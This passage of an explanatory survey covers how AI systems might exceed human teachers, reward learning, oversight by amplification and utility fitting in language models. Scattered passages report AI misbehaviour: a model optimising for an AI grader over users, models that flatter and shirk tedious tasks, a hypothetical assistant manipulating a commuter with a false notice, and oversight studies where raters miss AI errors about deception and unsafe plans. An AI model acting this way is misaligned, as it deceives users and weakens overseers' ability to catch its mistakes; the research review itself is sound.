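Even imitators can do better than the table suggests, because most of them learn from many people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next move in chess games from Lichess, using only games by players below a maximum rating. The training data included the written moves and the results, but not the board or the rules. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

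Suppose in some position each player finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one of three blunders, each 20 per cent of the time. A network that predicts these players perfectly gives the moves the same probabilities. If it picks moves at random in those proportions, it also plays the best one 40 per cent of the time. But its users can shift probability towards the most likely moves by lowering a setting called temperature. With the temperature near zero, the network plays the best move almost every time. In effect, the players vote on each move, and the best one wins because their mistakes are split among three blunders.

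Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the players face the same positions, the network needs a low temperature to outperform the best of them. Without it, the network's expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's score. In the experiment, the networks outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. For the network limited to players rated 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Much of the gain came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious damage.

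Voting doesn't help when the voters share a mistake. If 60 per cent of players fall for the same trap, the low-temperature network makes the same mistake every time. Similarly, if a misinformed commuter takes the bus on 95 per cent of mornings, a low-temperature copy would take it every morning. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out.

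People also know different things, and a model can combine what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts about fictional people and places. In one test, 100 simulated experts each knew a random fifth of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly.

The experts' errors in that test were independent, but a model can also be right despite common misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right only about their own field, and each writes 90 per cent of the text on that field. A model that copies the mixture is right 90 per cent of the time in both fields, while each expert averages 50 per cent across the two. With enough such specialists, Abreu and colleagues' models became almost perfectly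 accurate, even when each specialist knew 1 per cent of the facts.

The hardest questions were ones that no single expert could answer. For example, the model had to name the capital of the country where a person was born, when one expert might know the country and another might know its capital. The model got 34 per cent of such questions right, and more than 60 per cent when it wrote down the intermediate step. A method based on simple word associations got 20 per cent.

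In each of these tests, the training data already contained the answer or the facts that implied it. Averaging can remove errors from what people wrote, but it can't supply a fact or strategy that is missing from all of it. Zhang and colleagues say their result isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, and Abreu and colleagues' framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

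### Judging an answer and producing one

Someone who can't find the way through a maze can still check whether a proposed route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this gap between producing and judging to explain a difference between two ways of training language models. RLHF trains them through a reward model, while DPO uses people's comparisons directly. RLHF usually works better, even though the reward model can't add information about what people prefer and Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the same language model under idealised conditions.

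The researchers compared two ways of training models to summarise posts. One set of models learned only from recorded human comparisons of summaries. For the other set, the language model wrote 25 new summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked them, and the researchers trained on the best and worst of each batch. The second method used no further human judgments, but its summaries beat reference summaries about 10 to 12 percentage points more often than the first method's, with GPT-4o as the judge.

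Swamy and colleagues argue that learning a simple rule for judging summaries takes less data than learning to write them well. Reinforcement learning then only has to search for summaries that satisfy the rule. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the language model chose summaries about as well as full-sized reward models did.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear if judging were as hard as producing. With two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, it shrank to about one point. It vanished when the score counted how many words a summary shared with a human-written reference. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The experiments also counted against several rival explanations, such as a benefit from more varied data, although the researchers accept that these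 may still play some part.

A model trained this way can write better than the people who judged it, but it can't go beyond their judgment, because the reward model learns only from their comparisons. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of training a reward model to disappear with unlimited comparisons, so its benefit is that it uses human judgments more efficiently.

### Whether imitation can teach a system to keep learning

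People surpass their teachers by continuing to learn, and Byrnes argues that imitation can't pass this ability on. He imagines a network trained to imitate a program that is learning to play the Atari game Breakout. Over a million steps, the program improves from random play by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. The imitator's weights stay fixed once its training ends. It might match the play it has seen, but Byrnes doubts it would keep improving for another ten million moves, as the program could.

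The copy could keep improving only if its temporary calculations reproduced the effect of millions of weight changes. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, perform a limited number of steps in sequence for each token they produce. Learning needs a long sequence of steps because each improvement builds on earlier ones.

Byrnes doesn't think a longer memory would solve this. Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then gave the model textbooks on the subject to read. A chapter on eigenvectors makes sense only to someone who already understands matrices, and a model with fixed weights would have to work out both ideas afresh for every token. Byrnes predicts it couldn't solve difficult new problems, though nobody has run the experiment. His argument is about pure imitation, and he doesn't conclude that language models can't become superintelligent.

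A strong reply is that a model can write notes to itself. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so a long chain of reasoning can contain far more sequential steps than the model can perform while producing one token. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to write explanations that it can easily use later. Byrnes answers that these notes are just more textbook material, which the model must still understand from scratch each time. But unlike a textbook, the notes could be tailored to that particular model, which could try many explanations and keep the ones that help. It would take experiments to find out how far this could go.

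Other critics blame the fixed weights rather than imitation. A designer could let the copy's weights keep changing and use imitation to find the rule for changing them. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if the designer already had a set of learning rules that included the right one. Once imitation had found the rule, the improvement would come from running it, which he doesn't count as imitation.

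One critic trained a small network with a running memory to imitate a simple algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning until step 100. A network can therefore acquire a simple way of learning by imitation, though choosing a slot machine requires no new concepts. More ambitious experiments have trained networks on the histories of other learning programs. Byrnes objects that in none of the experiments he has examined does the trained network do much better than anything in its training data.

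### Helping the overseer

Amplification is meant to raise the limit set by human judgment. In Christiano's scheme, an overseer splits a question that is too hard into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant, and combines their answers. Designers then train a new assistant to reach the same conclusions directly. The overseer uses copies of this better assistant to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. For example, a commuter couldn't assess a new timetable for a whole city alone, but might manage it if some assistants each checked one railway line and others looked for conflicts between lines.

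The scheme requires that people can divide hard judgments into easier ones, and that errors don't build up from one round to the next. It therefore depends heavily on whether people with AI help still catch the AI's mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this with raters who checked facts in AI-written text. An AI assistant made the raters more accurate. Showing them its verdict, confidence and explanation led them to rely on it too much, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

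A larger study found less benefit. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people working without help were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and an AI model was right 65.3 per cent of the time. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would therefore score

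65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw three possible answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet, in random order and each with a reason. In the second, Google's model Gemini divided the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| Accuracy of the human groups | Three candidate answers | Question divided into parts |
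|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the AI got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Spotting detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

With either kind of help, people agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it less often when it was wrong. People often failed to choose the correct answer even when it was one of the three candidates they saw. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 per cent of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of deciding automatically whether to trust the person or the AI. On average, the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was better overall.

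Each kind of help used a different model, and the researchers don't treat the differences between groups as proof of cause. Gemini also filled in nearly all the parts in one set of questions, so raters had little to do except review its answers. Neither study trained a new assistant on the assisted judgments, so each tests one step of amplification, not the repeated process. But if people miss more of the assistant's errors at that step, those errors will enter the next assistant's training.

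### Proofs and freelance work in 2026

AI systems have produced mathematics that they couldn't have copied from anyone. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős studied. The problem is to find how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found an infinite family of arrangements better than those based on a square grid, which mathematicians had long believed were essentially the best possible. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography. An internal version of the model Astra found them, using computation that would cost customers about $2,000.

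OpenAI says it trains its models with reinforcement learning as well as the initial imitation of text. When it released its reasoning model o3 in 2025, OpenAI reported that it had used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as before and that performance had kept improving. Later that year, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose system developed with reinforcement learning, and critics complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its design and training data. The unit distance result also came from a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the released version of Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

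These accounts don't establish what the reinforcement learning rewarded. A program that checks proofs could supply a reward that is very hard to fool, but the model wrote the 2025 proofs in ordinary language, and former olympiad winners graded them. For the August results, Astra found the arguments before translating them into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean check confirmed those results, but it doesn't show that Lean was used in training.

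Models do much worse on freelance work, which a computer can't check in the same way, although the gap is closing quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) measures how often human evaluators consider an AI's work on projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis at least as good as a paid professional's. The best score was 2.5 per cent when the test first appeared, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 raised it to 15.8 per cent.

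A poor training signal might explain part of the gap. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, solves extremely hard problems but optimizes for what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, and freelance projects also differ from proofs in other ways. A model can become famous for solving a few math problems even if it fails on many others, but one weak part can spoil a whole freelance project. Freelance projects also often depend on context that nobody has written down.

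The mathematical results show that a system can surpass people without first learning their values, since a proof is valid whatever the mathematician wants. They fit the view that the limit is set by the ability to recognise a good result. Training on machine-checkable rewards could also explain them, but the published accounts don't show that it did. Those who favour inferring rewards are right that a system needs some standard beyond its teacher's behaviour, and in mathematics that standard is whether the proof is valid. A computer can also check which of the commuter's two routes is faster, but it would need other evidence to know whether the commuter wants the faster one.

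## What is lost when mistakes cannot be told from wishes

Suppose a system chooses the route for the commuter, who has taken the bus every morning so far. It scores 10 for the route the commuter would want if they knew the timetable, and 0 for the other one. The commuter may take the bus because they like it, in which case the bus is the right route, or because they want speed and wrongly think the train isn't running, in which case the right route is the train.

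An imitator trained on those mornings takes the bus. That suits the commuter who likes it and fails the misinformed one.

An approval-directed agent does the same if the commuter rates its suggestions on the spot. If each commuter checks the timetable before rating, the agent serves both. But if the overseer is a transport planner who knows that the train runs and assumes that everyone wants to save time, the planner would approve of the train for both commuters, treating one commuter's wish as a mistake to be corrected.

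Outcome judgments can go wrong in the same way. A commuter who compares full records of a morning by bus and a morning by train will pick the one they like better. A paid rater who sees only the arrival times will pick the train because it arrives earlier, even if the commuter prefers the bus. The rater is right about the times but doesn't know how much the commuter enjoys the ride.

| Design | Wants speed, misinformed | Likes the bus |
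|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 10 |
| Approval, commuter answers at once | 0 | 10 |
| Approval, commuter checks the timetable | 10 | 10 |
| Approval, overseer thinks everyone wants speed | 10 | 0 |
| Outcome judgments, commuter compares whole mornings | 10 | 10 |
| Outcome judgments, paid rater compares arrival times | 10 | 0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes an informed commuter | 0 | 10 |
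| Assistance game, assistant mentions the train | 8 | 8 |

The assistance game scores 8 because its earlier calculation included the penalty for interrupting the commuter and the chance of a slip, both of which the other rows omit.

A system that has only the record of bus rides must choose the same route for both commuters, so its two scores always add up to 10. Assuming a different planner only changes which commuter it fails. The designs that serve both commuters use how each commuter responds once they know about the train, which the record doesn't show. Approval and outcome judgments can supply this information without anyone working out the person's beliefs or rewards, but they require a well-informed judgment from the person making the journey.

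### When the world changes and the goal does not

Knowing people's reward functions helps predict what they will do when their circumstances change. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a train line that shuts. Commuters who care differently about speed, cost and crowding will choose different new routes, which a planner could predict from their rewards but not from a record of their old journeys.

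Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) ran the best-known early test of this idea in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy copied from the healthy ant had been nearly optimal before this change but scored −58.8 after it. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored 130.3 by making the ant turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward closed about half of the gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

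Another reward-learning method scored about −44 on the same test, hardly better than copying, but it had also done badly with a healthy ant.

Even a reward that explains the original behaviour perfectly can fail when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues trace this to potential shaping, which adds terms to a reward without changing behaviour. Those terms may no longer cancel out when actions have different results. For example, an observer might infer a reward for boarding the 7.40 bus because boarding it always led to the office. If the bus company then diverts the bus, a system with this reward will still board it. Fu and colleagues avoided the problem by making the learned reward depend only on the current situation. In some kinds of environment, this provably gives a reward that works however the world changes, as long as the true reward also depends only on the situation.

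Without such restrictions, there is no general guarantee. Skalse and Abate proved that many models of behaviour leave the reward too ambiguous to ensure good plans in an environment that responds differently to actions. Even a small change in the discount rate causes trouble. Watching the same person in several environments helps. Earlier researchers had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough if the observer knows the person's whole policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that the same conditions guarantee nothing when the observer has only a sample of behaviour. In that case, it also matters how much the environments differ.

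*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest recent comparison. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert, and the researchers then tested it in 1,000 unfamiliar environments. The table gives the worst shortfall from the expert's performance, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The training environments either all differed from one another about equally, or some were much alike and others very different.

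| What the system learned | Evenly varied training | Unevenly varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy, from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, from each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, from environments the learner chose | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than a copied policy. With evenly varied training, most of the improvement came from seeing several environments, and an imitator could also benefit from this. Learning a reward made a large difference only when the training was uneven and the learner chose where to watch the expert. In a related test with mazes, the learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. There, the expert wandered evenly, which showed that none of the reachable squares was worth more than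 another.

Tran and colleagues changed a simulated recommendation service so that it offered people less of their favourite genre. Copying people's behaviour worked about as well as learning their rewards before the change, but got worse as the change grew. Two methods that learned a separate reward for each person also did badly, and their scores fell by about 17 percentage points for every extra tenth of the time that people spent in situations missing from their own records. The scores of Tran and colleagues' method held steady. It treats each person's behaviour as a mixture of a few shared patterns, so one person's record can fill the gaps in another's. They tested how the methods handled unfamiliar situations in only one of their three simulated settings, because the changes they tried in the other two didn't move people far enough from familiar ones.

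Evidence from real behaviour is harder to interpret. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) studied 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. Imitation models predicted the ships' next moves best, giving the actual move a typical probability of about 44 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for a model that learned a reward with a neural network. The researchers then froze each learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. With most of the neural-network rewards, the new agents reached the right destination in 59 to 81 per cent of trials, but with one older implementation the rate was only 35 per cent and varied widely between runs. The highest rate came from the method of Fu and colleagues, with a reward that depended only on the situation.

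An agent trained on a simpler reward, a weighted sum of 20 features, reached the destination in up to 38.5 per cent of trials. With more training the figure fell to 17.5 per cent, because the agent learned to loiter where the reward was high. The study doesn't show that rewards beat copying, because the new agents sailed in the same simulated Arctic and the researchers didn't measure how often the plain imitation models reached their destinations. A training signal from a different imitation method, which scores how much a move resembles the ships' own, did about as well as most of the learned rewards, at 62 per cent.

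Errors in a learned reward also pass into any plan built on it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the usual procedure of learning the reward in one environment and then planning in another. Solving both problems together removes most of the direct effect of small errors from the first environment.

Learned rewards can work better than copied policies when conditions change, but only if the learner has seen enough variety or has restricted the reward in the right way. Most of these experiments also avoid the commuter's problem, because their simulated experts know how the world works and the learner knows roughly how those experts plan. If an observer wrongly infers that the commuter likes buses, that reward may still transfer well, and the system will look for another bus when the route closes.

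The imitators in these tests were small and were trained on only one task. An imitator trained on data from many people might have had examples of how they cope when a line shuts. An approval-directed agent can also ask its overseer about the new situation, but it is then limited by how well the overseer understands that situation.

### Saying when a system has manipulated someone

If we know what a person wants, we have a standard for whether a machine has led them away from it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use this to define when a machine overrides a person's reward function. Given a planner and a reward R that fit the person's behaviour, the regret of the machine's action a is

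Reg(a, R) = max V(b, R) − V(a, R)

where V(a, R) is the return the person gets, measured by R, after the machine takes action a, and the maximum is over every action b the machine could have taken. The machine overrides the person if this regret is high.

Suppose a commuter wants speed and, when correctly informed, takes the train every day, which is worth 10 to them. An assistant working for the bus company shows them a false cancellation notice, and they switch to the bus, which is worth 0. The regret is 10, so the assistant has overridden them. But the same behaviour fits a commuter who knows the notice is false and enjoys the bus on days when a notice appears. In that case, the regret would be 0. The definition of overriding therefore works only after someone has chosen between the two explanations.

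Even with the right explanation, the definition of overriding someone gives odd results. Suppose a commuter already believes the train isn't running, and an assistant could hypnotise them into taking it. Leaving the commuter alone counts as overriding them because it has a regret of 10, but hypnotising them doesn't because it has a regret of 0. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition has no natural starting point and doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. They conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

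Other definitions are based on how the machine influences people rather than on what they want. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Under this definition, the false notice is manipulation whatever the commuter wants, and the hypnosis presumably is too. Applying the definition doesn't require a reward function, although "deliberately" requires some account of what the machine was trying to do.

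According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence. One popular test is whether the influence is hidden from the person. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test counts some legitimate influence as manipulation and misses some real manipulation. Doing without a reward function therefore gives up one definition of manipulation, and that definition had serious faults.

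### Comparing people and inspecting what was learned

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last seat on the train. Copies of Ana and Ben would each try to take it, and we couldn't tell from the copies who needs it more. We could compare the sizes of their rewards if behaviour determined them, but it doesn't. Under the noisily rational rule, the odds between two actions depend on β multiplied by the gap in value. If Ana's choices fit a gap of 15 with β at 0.1, they fit a gap of 30 with β at 0.05 equally well. If Ben has a gap of 20 with β at 0.1, he should get the seat when Ana's gap is 15 but not when it is 30.

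Economists have long disagreed about whether utility measures welfare that we can compare between people or only represents each person's own ranking of options. Comparing Ana's utility with Ben's requires a common scale, which is another normative assumption. An overseer could judge who should have the seat, but the decision would then depend on how the overseer weighs their interests. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, prefer rules that the people affected could agree on, and a first-come, first-served queue is a familiar example.

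A learned reward can also be easier to check than a policy. In another of Fu and colleagues' tests, an agent had to go round the left side of a wall to reach a target, and later round the right. A copy of its policy would show only the left-hand route. A map of the learned reward shows the target, so an engineer could tell what the agent was trying to reach. But a map of a shaped reward can mislead. In a small random environment, a learned reward that depended only on the situation matched the true one, while one that could also depend on the action looked quite different.

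In the Arctic study, the weighted sum of features was the easiest reward to read and produced the most realistic routes, but it was the worst at predicting the ships' next moves. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also gave each ship a set of hidden numbers to represent its own preferences, but predictions were worse than with one reward shared by all ships. The numbers mostly repeated facts already in the data, such as the ship's recorded characteristics. Ships did differ in speed, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers compared ships on the same route, so the apparent differences in preferences were largely differences in circumstances.

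### Where there may be no split to find

We have described these losses assuming that the person has a reward function we could recover with enough information, but some wishes don't divide neatly into beliefs and rewards. Someone may know that a roller coaster is safe and enjoy it because it feels dangerous. Treating the fear as an error and removing it would also remove the pleasure. A believer may want never to lose their faith and also want to know the truth, confident that the two can't conflict. An assistant that corrects their beliefs would fulfill the second wish but defeat the first. People also care how an outcome came about, and may resent a good one that someone tricked them into.

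Sotala (2016) makes a similar complaint about utility functions in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and it is hard to represent that conflict in a single ranking of outcomes. A ranking also doesn't show how to extend a value to something new. Under American law, landowners once owned the air above their land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. A record of what landowners preferred, without their reasons, wouldn't have supported that judgment.

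Tan and colleagues argue more generally that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which may not share a common scale. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom may prefer neither option, without finding them equally good. A reward function gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or treat them as equal. It is also poorly suited to representing wishes that stretch over time, such as keeping a promise, unless the description of each situation includes the relevant history.

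A machine that can't separate beliefs from rewards can't tell whether a person has become better informed or changed their values. A commuter who learns about a train has the same goal as before and a better idea of how to reach it. Someone who takes up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or who learns to accept an oppressive life, may end up with different values. Their later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones, so more information can't settle which ones a machine should serve. Serving whatever the person currently wants gives the machine an incentive to change those wants.

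Tan and colleagues think some things about human error can still be learned. They suggest treating mistakes as the result of using limited time and thought sensibly (resource rationality), and giving more weight to choices people made after long deliberation. This may avoid some of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. It makes the perverse commuter who wants the slowest journey and always picks the wrong route look implausible. It does less to separate the two ordinary commuters, because someone who likes the bus and someone who is sure the train isn't running both have little reason to look up the timetable. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such approaches extremely difficult in practice. They also say the approach assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

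The argument against separating beliefs from rewards is weakest for the commuter. Tan and colleagues accept scalar rewards in narrow settings such as travel planning, because people there usually know how to trade time against comfort. A commuter who wants the fastest route but does not realize that it is the train loses fifteen minutes every morning, and would probably agree on finding out. The commuter has still lost that time even if people construct their values rather than simply having them.

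Tan and colleagues propose a different target for general-purpose assistants, the standard of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people it affects. A standard might require an assistant to mention a faster train and then respect the answer. That would serve both commuters without inferring what either wants. A standard for the addict would be harder to write, because the people negotiating it would have to decide when an assistant should help with the wish for the drug and when with the wish to be rid of it.

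## Does a utility function come back in another form?

None of the designs that avoid separating the commuter's beliefs from their values requires a written account of those values. A sceptic can reply that the designs must still contain an implicit account, since any system that acts sensibly behaves as if it valued some outcomes more than others. On this view, the designs only hide the split between beliefs and values.

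Whether that is right depends on where the split between beliefs and values is supposed to be hidden. It could be in the commuter, whose beliefs and values may or may not be cleanly separable. It could be in the designer's model of the commuter, which includes the split in inverse reinforcement learning but not in imitation. Or it could be in the trained system, which may have formed beliefs and values of its own. An argument for a split in one of these places is often no evidence of a split in the others.

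### The utility function that every system has

The sceptic is right in one sense, because any system perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards it for doing whatever it does, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy-planner pair. That includes a copy of the commuter, a thermostat and a robot that only twitches.

Such a function is useless for prediction. An observer would have to know what the commuter does on the morning of a bus strike before filling in the function's value for that morning. With a function that counts minutes of travel, the observer could predict what the commuter does.

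A utility function is informative when it contains far fewer numbers than the choices it accounts for. With 500 outcomes there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, so an agent could make 124,750 unrelated choices. If 500 numbers, one per outcome, predict nearly all of those choices, the choices have a structure that most sets of choices lack. Researchers have run almost exactly this test on language models.

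### Whether coherence implies goals

Some writers on AI risk thought that a capable enough system must have a meaningful utility function. They imagined an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving the agent where it started but three pennies poorer. A clever agent would avoid such losses. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. These writers concluded that a powerful AI would pursue goals, and that a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

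Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion does not follow, because the theorems allow utility functions over whole histories of the world. The agent with the fruit may value histories in which it trades in circles, in which case it has lost nothing by its own standards. The twitching robot also satisfies the theorems, and no trader can exploit it because it wants nothing. The conclusion about danger requires the added premise that the system cares how things turn out. Shah argues that this premise must come from facts about how people build AI.

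*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's objection is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where she describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Another critic argued that the pressure towards goals comes from training. If a system is graded on later outcomes during training, strategies that run in circles will be penalised, so a preference for circular histories is unlikely to survive. Shah also thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he treats this as a prediction about people and not a consequence of the theorems.

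I think Shah is right about the theorems, and his critics are right that training can supply what the theorems lack.

Once the argument rests on training, it applies to some designs more than others. Training on judgments of finished results grades the agent on outcomes, so the missing premise is plausible there. MONA leaves later rewards out of training, which weakens the pressure. A pure imitator is not graded on outcomes, although it may pick up goals from the people it copies. The dispute concerns the trained system, so it gives no reason to think that the designer has implicitly modelled the commuter's values, or that the commuter has coherent values to model.

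### Coherent preferences that leave belief and value open

Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arises because a person may be irrational. But in one of the main versions of decision theory, even a perfectly coherent commuter's preferences need not determine what the commuter believes and values.

In this version, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, an agent ranks propositions such as "I arrive on time" by how welcome the news would be. Each proposition has a probability P and a value V. If a proposition can come true in several ways, its value is the average of their values, weighted by probability. For two ways, A and B, that exclude each other,

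V(A or B) = (P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The Jeffrey–Bolker result is that a different pair, P′ and V′, can give exactly the same ranking:

P′(A) = P(A)(cV(A) + d)

V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

The constants must meet three conditions. To preserve the ranking, ad − bc must be positive. To keep the probabilities positive, cV(A) + d must be positive for every proposition A with positive probability. To make the probabilities add up to 1, cV(T) + d must equal 1, where T is a proposition certain to be true.

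Suppose the commuter gives probability 0.5 to arriving on time, which is worth 1, and 0.5 to arriving late, which is worth −1. The average, V(T), is 0. Now let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. Then ad − bc is 1, and cV + d is 1.5 for arriving on time, 0.5 for arriving late and 1 for T, so all three conditions hold. The new figures are

On time: P′ = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and V′ = 1 / 1.5 = 2/3

Late: P′ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and V′ = −1 / 0.5 = −2

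The average is still 0, because 0.75 × 2/3 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. The ranking is also the same, because V′ = V / (0.5V + 1) increases with V in this range. Dividing the outcomes more finely, for instance into arriving on time with and without a seat, would not help. P′ and the product P′V′ still add up across the finer outcomes, so the new averages stay consistent.

If the railway's records show that 75 per cent of trains arrive on time, the first pair describes a commuter with a false belief, and the second describes one who has the odds right and minds being late more. An assistant could not determine which description is correct from a ranking of propositions, however long.

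The more extreme the values are, the less the probabilities can shift. In this example c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the probability of arriving on time could be anything between 0 and 1. If the commuter's other possible outcomes ranged from −10 to 10 and the overall average stayed at 0, c would have to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the probability of arriving on time could only vary between 0.45 and 0.55. If values had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0, which would fix the probabilities. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes the case in which the probabilities are unique from the one in which these transformations apply.

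Other theories avoid the ambiguity by assuming more. *realism and representations in decision theory* points out that Leonard Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function but requires infinitely many states of the world. Savage also had to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

The Jeffrey–Bolker result applies directly to the commuter, and so to any designer who models the commuter from preferences alone. It is milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it never reverses a preference. But it undermines the sceptic's view that the designs conceal a single true split between beliefs and rewards, because the same coherent preferences can be split in several ways.

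### Utilities fitted to language models

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, but researchers can test whether one describes its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent, and asked which they preferred. They usually repeated each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the value of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around an average μ with variance σ²:

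P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model gives the one with the higher average an 84 per cent chance of being preferred.

Larger models fitted this description better. Random choices would be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices were circular less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. No developer would have chosen some of the fitted values. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

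These were mostly stated preferences, with nothing at stake. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, or at least begin them. The models tended to avoid longer versions of tedious tasks, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues suspect the second habit is a hidden form of the flattery that training on human ratings encourages. They argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of the other preferences, but they had no models from before that training to compare.

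More capable models again made fewer circular choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this may reflect some models' habit of picking an option because it is listed first, or because it is listed second. When models with a strong habit were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work tasks, and the latter was not statistically significant. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose, and average it out. Wang and colleagues count the resulting circular choices as incoherence whatever their cause. How coherent a model appears therefore depends partly on how researchers treat this habit.

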